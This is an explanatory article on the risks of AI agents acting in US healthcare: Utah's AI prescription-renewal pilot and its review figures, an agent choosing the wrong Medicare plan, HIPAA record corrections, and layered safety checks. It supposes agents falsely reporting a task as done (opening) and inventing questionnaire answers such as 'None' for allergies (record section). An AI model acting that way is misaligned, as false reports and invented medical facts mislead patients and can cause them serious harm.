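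An agent that falsely reports finishing a task can be just as harmful. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a patient who had run out of blood pressure medication days earlier and couldn't get a new prescription by phone. The patient waited four hours in the emergency room and paid many times the price of an office visit. This case didn't involve an agent, but a patient who believed an agent's false report that a refill was on its way could end up in the same position.

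### Utah's refill pilot

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions with an AI chatbot. Unlike a web agent, the chatbot judges the request instead of submitting it for the patient. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal works roughly like this:

1. The patient confirms their identity, chooses from a list of about 190 medicines and pays $4.
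2. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription.
3. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

The list of drugs the AI can renew excludes injectables and ADHD drugs, among others, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. In the first phase, doctors review every decision before it reaches a pharmacy. In later phases, they review decisions only afterwards.

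Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, assuming that the 97 percent refers to recommended renewals.

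| Outcome | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI does not recommend renewal, doctor agrees | 193 |
| AI does not recommend renewal, doctor finds this too cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure is generous, because the second doctor apparently saw only the cases the first had questioned. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, it counted as a success. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has since started an independent review.

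Journalists later obtained figures for January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter at most. That is far below 72 percent, so the two figures probably measure different things, and the later one may include requests that patients abandoned. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2 percent of its completed requests.

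Doctronic reports no adverse events, but there have been too few renewals for this to be very reassuring. If one renewal in 200 caused harm, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no harm in 600 renewals. An outdated dose may also take longer than nine months to do noticeable damage. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that there were no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

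A patient could also have a web agent fill in the chatbot's questionnaire. No study seems to have tested this. If the agent answers "no" to a question about side effects because the patient never mentioned any, the chatbot may have no information that contradicts it. A second Utah pilot, August AI, compares each request with pharmacy data and screens for drug interactions and gaps in treatment, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Those checks could catch a wrong medicine, but probably not an invented answer about side effects.

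### Enrolling in the wrong health plan

Suppose a 70-year-old asks an agent to "enrol me in the cheapest Medicare plan that covers my heart doctor and my pills". Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 or over. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage 2027 Spotlight*, 55 percent of those eligible have a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative that usually restricts which doctors they can see. For 2027, the average person can choose from 16 HMOs, which generally pay only for doctors in their network, and 11 local PPOs, which also pay part of the cost of seeing other doctors.

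On 1 December 2026, the agent enrols the user in an HMO with no premium. The plan excludes the user's heart doctor and one of their drugs.

The agent could make this mistake even if it read every page correctly. Medicare's plan comparison website, Plan Finder, recently started showing which doctors belong to each plan. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, took the 2026 listings from an outside vendor and planned to use the insurers' own data for 2027. Even a correct listing can mislead. Terzo (2026) points out in *Her 2027 Advantage Plan Will Keep Her Doctor In Network* that a green check beside a doctor doesn't show what the local hospital has decided about its contract with the plan. The Medicare Rights Center recommends confirming the details with the plan and keeping notes of the conversation.

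The loss depends on how soon the user changes plans. In an invented example, the right plan costs $20 a month, plus $40 for each visit to the heart doctor and $40 for each month's supply of the drug. The wrong plan has no premium, but the user pays $250 a visit and $180 a month for the drug. The wrong plan therefore costs the user an extra $120 a month, plus another $210 in January, April, July and October, when the user visits the doctor.

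| When the user asks to change | New plan starts | Extra cost in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 | $0 |
| January | 1 February | $330 |
| March | 1 April | $570 |
| At the next open enrolment | 1 January 2028 | $2,280 |

Medicare's caps on yearly spending would probably not help, because spending on doctors and drugs that the plan doesn't cover generally doesn't count towards them. In 2027, a Medicare Advantage plan can make a member pay up to $9,850 for care within its network, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Medicare Open Enrollment Starts Tomorrow. Here's What the Ads Won't Tell You*, and the cap on drug costs is $2,400. The user could avoid some of the bills by choosing a heart doctor in the network, but might wait months for a first appointment.

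A pharmacist would probably discover the drug problem in January, when the insurer rejects the claim. The doctor's office may not discover the network problem until it bills the plan after the visit. If the user learns of it from a bill in April, the easiest ways to change plans will no longer be available.

The main routes back depend on the date:

- Until open enrolment ends on 7 December, the user can simply choose another plan.
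- From 1 January to 31 March, someone in a Medicare Advantage plan can change once, to another such plan or to traditional Medicare. The change takes effect on the first day of the next month, according to County News Online.
- After March, the user generally needs a special enrolment period, which Medicare allows for events such as moving outside the plan's area. A single doctor leaving the network usually doesn't count, AARP notes.
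- People in their first Medicare Advantage plan may have a trial right to return to traditional Medicare within 12 months. WTOP's *How to Change Medicare Plans in 2026* (2026) reports that CMS has strengthened this right.

Returning to traditional Medicare can be expensive because it has no cap on what patients pay for medical care, as KFF Health News' *Medicare Open Enrollment* explains. Many people therefore buy extra insurance called Medigap, but outside certain protected periods, insurers in most states can refuse to sell it to someone because of their health. A user with a heart condition might do better to choose another Medicare Advantage plan.

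CMS's *NEW Special Election Period for Incorrect Provider Information in Medicare Plan Finder* (2026) also lets people change plans if they enrolled through Plan Finder and found within three months that their preferred doctor wasn't in the network. They have to phone Medicare and state that the information was wrong. This temporary option covers only plans that started between 1 January and 1 December 2026, so it won't help the user in the example unless CMS extends it.

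The source of the mistake also matters. A user with 2026 coverage may qualify for the special enrollment period if Plan Finder listed the doctor wrongly, but not if the agent misread a correct listing or relied on the insurer's own website. A user who asks an agent to choose a plan should therefore keep a screenshot of the Plan Finder listing.

The problem with the drug may be easier to fix than the one with the heart doctor. The user's doctor can ask the plan for an exception to cover the drug, and new members can usually get a temporary supply in the meantime. Both options can prevent missed doses, though neither helps with the heart doctor.

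The Marketplace, where people buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, has no equivalent of Medicare's January-to-March change period. After open enrolment closes, a buyer can generally change plans only after an event such as marriage, a move or the loss of other coverage. Federal rules also allow a change after some errors by the Marketplace or by people who officially help with enrolment, but a mistake by the buyer's own AI agent probably wouldn't qualify.

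### Correcting a medical record

Patients often have to fill in a portal questionnaire about their allergies, medicines and symptoms before a visit. As it might with other required fields, an agent that doesn't know an answer may invent one, for example by selecting "None" for drug allergies. A doctor might then prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, which could cause serious harm.

The patient should phone the clinic immediately if an entry could affect treatment. The formal procedure is much slower. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, patients can ask a provider or insurer to amend the records it keeps about them. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020):

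1. The patient sends a request. The provider may require it in writing, with a reason, if it tells patients so beforehand.
2. The provider has 60 days to accept or refuse. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing.
3. If it accepts, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the correction. It doesn't have to delete the original entry.
4. It must then make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names. It must also try to inform anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's harm.

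If the patient sends the request on 1 April, the provider has until 31 May, or 30 June with the extension. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, or if someone else created the information and is still available to amend it. A false answer entered by an agent could lead to a dispute, because the clinic might argue that the patient created it. But if a doctor copied that answer into a note, the clinic created the note.

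A patient whose request is refused can submit a statement of disagreement. The provider may write a rebuttal, but it must include the dispute, or an accurate summary of it, whenever it later shares the disputed information.

A correction may still not reach every copy. Suppose the clinic had already shared the false answer with a specialist and an insurer. If the clinic tells them about the amendment, HIPAA requires them to amend their own records too. But the clinic might not know that the specialist passed the answer on to a hospital. The patient can't easily trace the copies either, because the list of disclosures patients can request under HIPAA omits those made for treatment and payment. Apps that HIPAA doesn't cover have no duty under it to correct anything. The patient should therefore ask the clinic who received the record, and contact the doctors and pharmacies that might act on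 the false answer.

### How reliable the last check is

Pharmacists are most likely to catch errors that conflict with their own records, such as a dangerous combination of drugs or a sudden change in dose. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists in Utah can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor. Pharmacists are less likely to catch a refill that was right six months ago but is wrong now. In a letter quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, Utah's medical licensing board warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

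Doctors can catch more errors if they have the necessary information. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, including the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic point out that Doctronic's public materials don't show that the system can see test results. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. Without that record, a doctor reviewing the AI's decision may see only what the patient or the patient's agent told the chatbot.

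Doctors also disagree with one another. In the pilot, the second doctor accepted about two-thirds of the renewals for which the first had wanted more information. The first doctor may sometimes have been too cautious, or the second too lenient, so doctors' agreement with the AI is an imperfect measure of safety.

The amount of checking will also fall as the pilot continues, though accounts of the second phase differ. Nonalgorithmic describes doctors reviewing the next 1,000 requests in each group of medicines after the AI has acted, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 percent sample. With that sample, doctors would see only about two of the 22 renewals in the table that neither doctor approved. Some patients might already have taken the medicine by the time a doctor reviewed the renewal.

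Several checks can also fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor and a pharmacist each catch 80 percent of errors. If their checks are independent, both miss only 4 percent. But if both rely on the same false allergy entry, the pharmacist may catch almost none of the errors the doctor missed, and nearly 20 percent may reach the patient. The patient can check more independently by comparing the label with the doctor's last instructions before taking the first dose.

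A patient harmed by an error that no one caught has no equivalent of a bank's dispute procedure. A malpractice claim usually requires proof that a professional was careless and that this caused the harm. That is difficult to prove if the doctor reasonably relied on answers from the patient's own agent. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and state that the service doesn't create a doctor–patient relationship, according to Nonalgorithmic.
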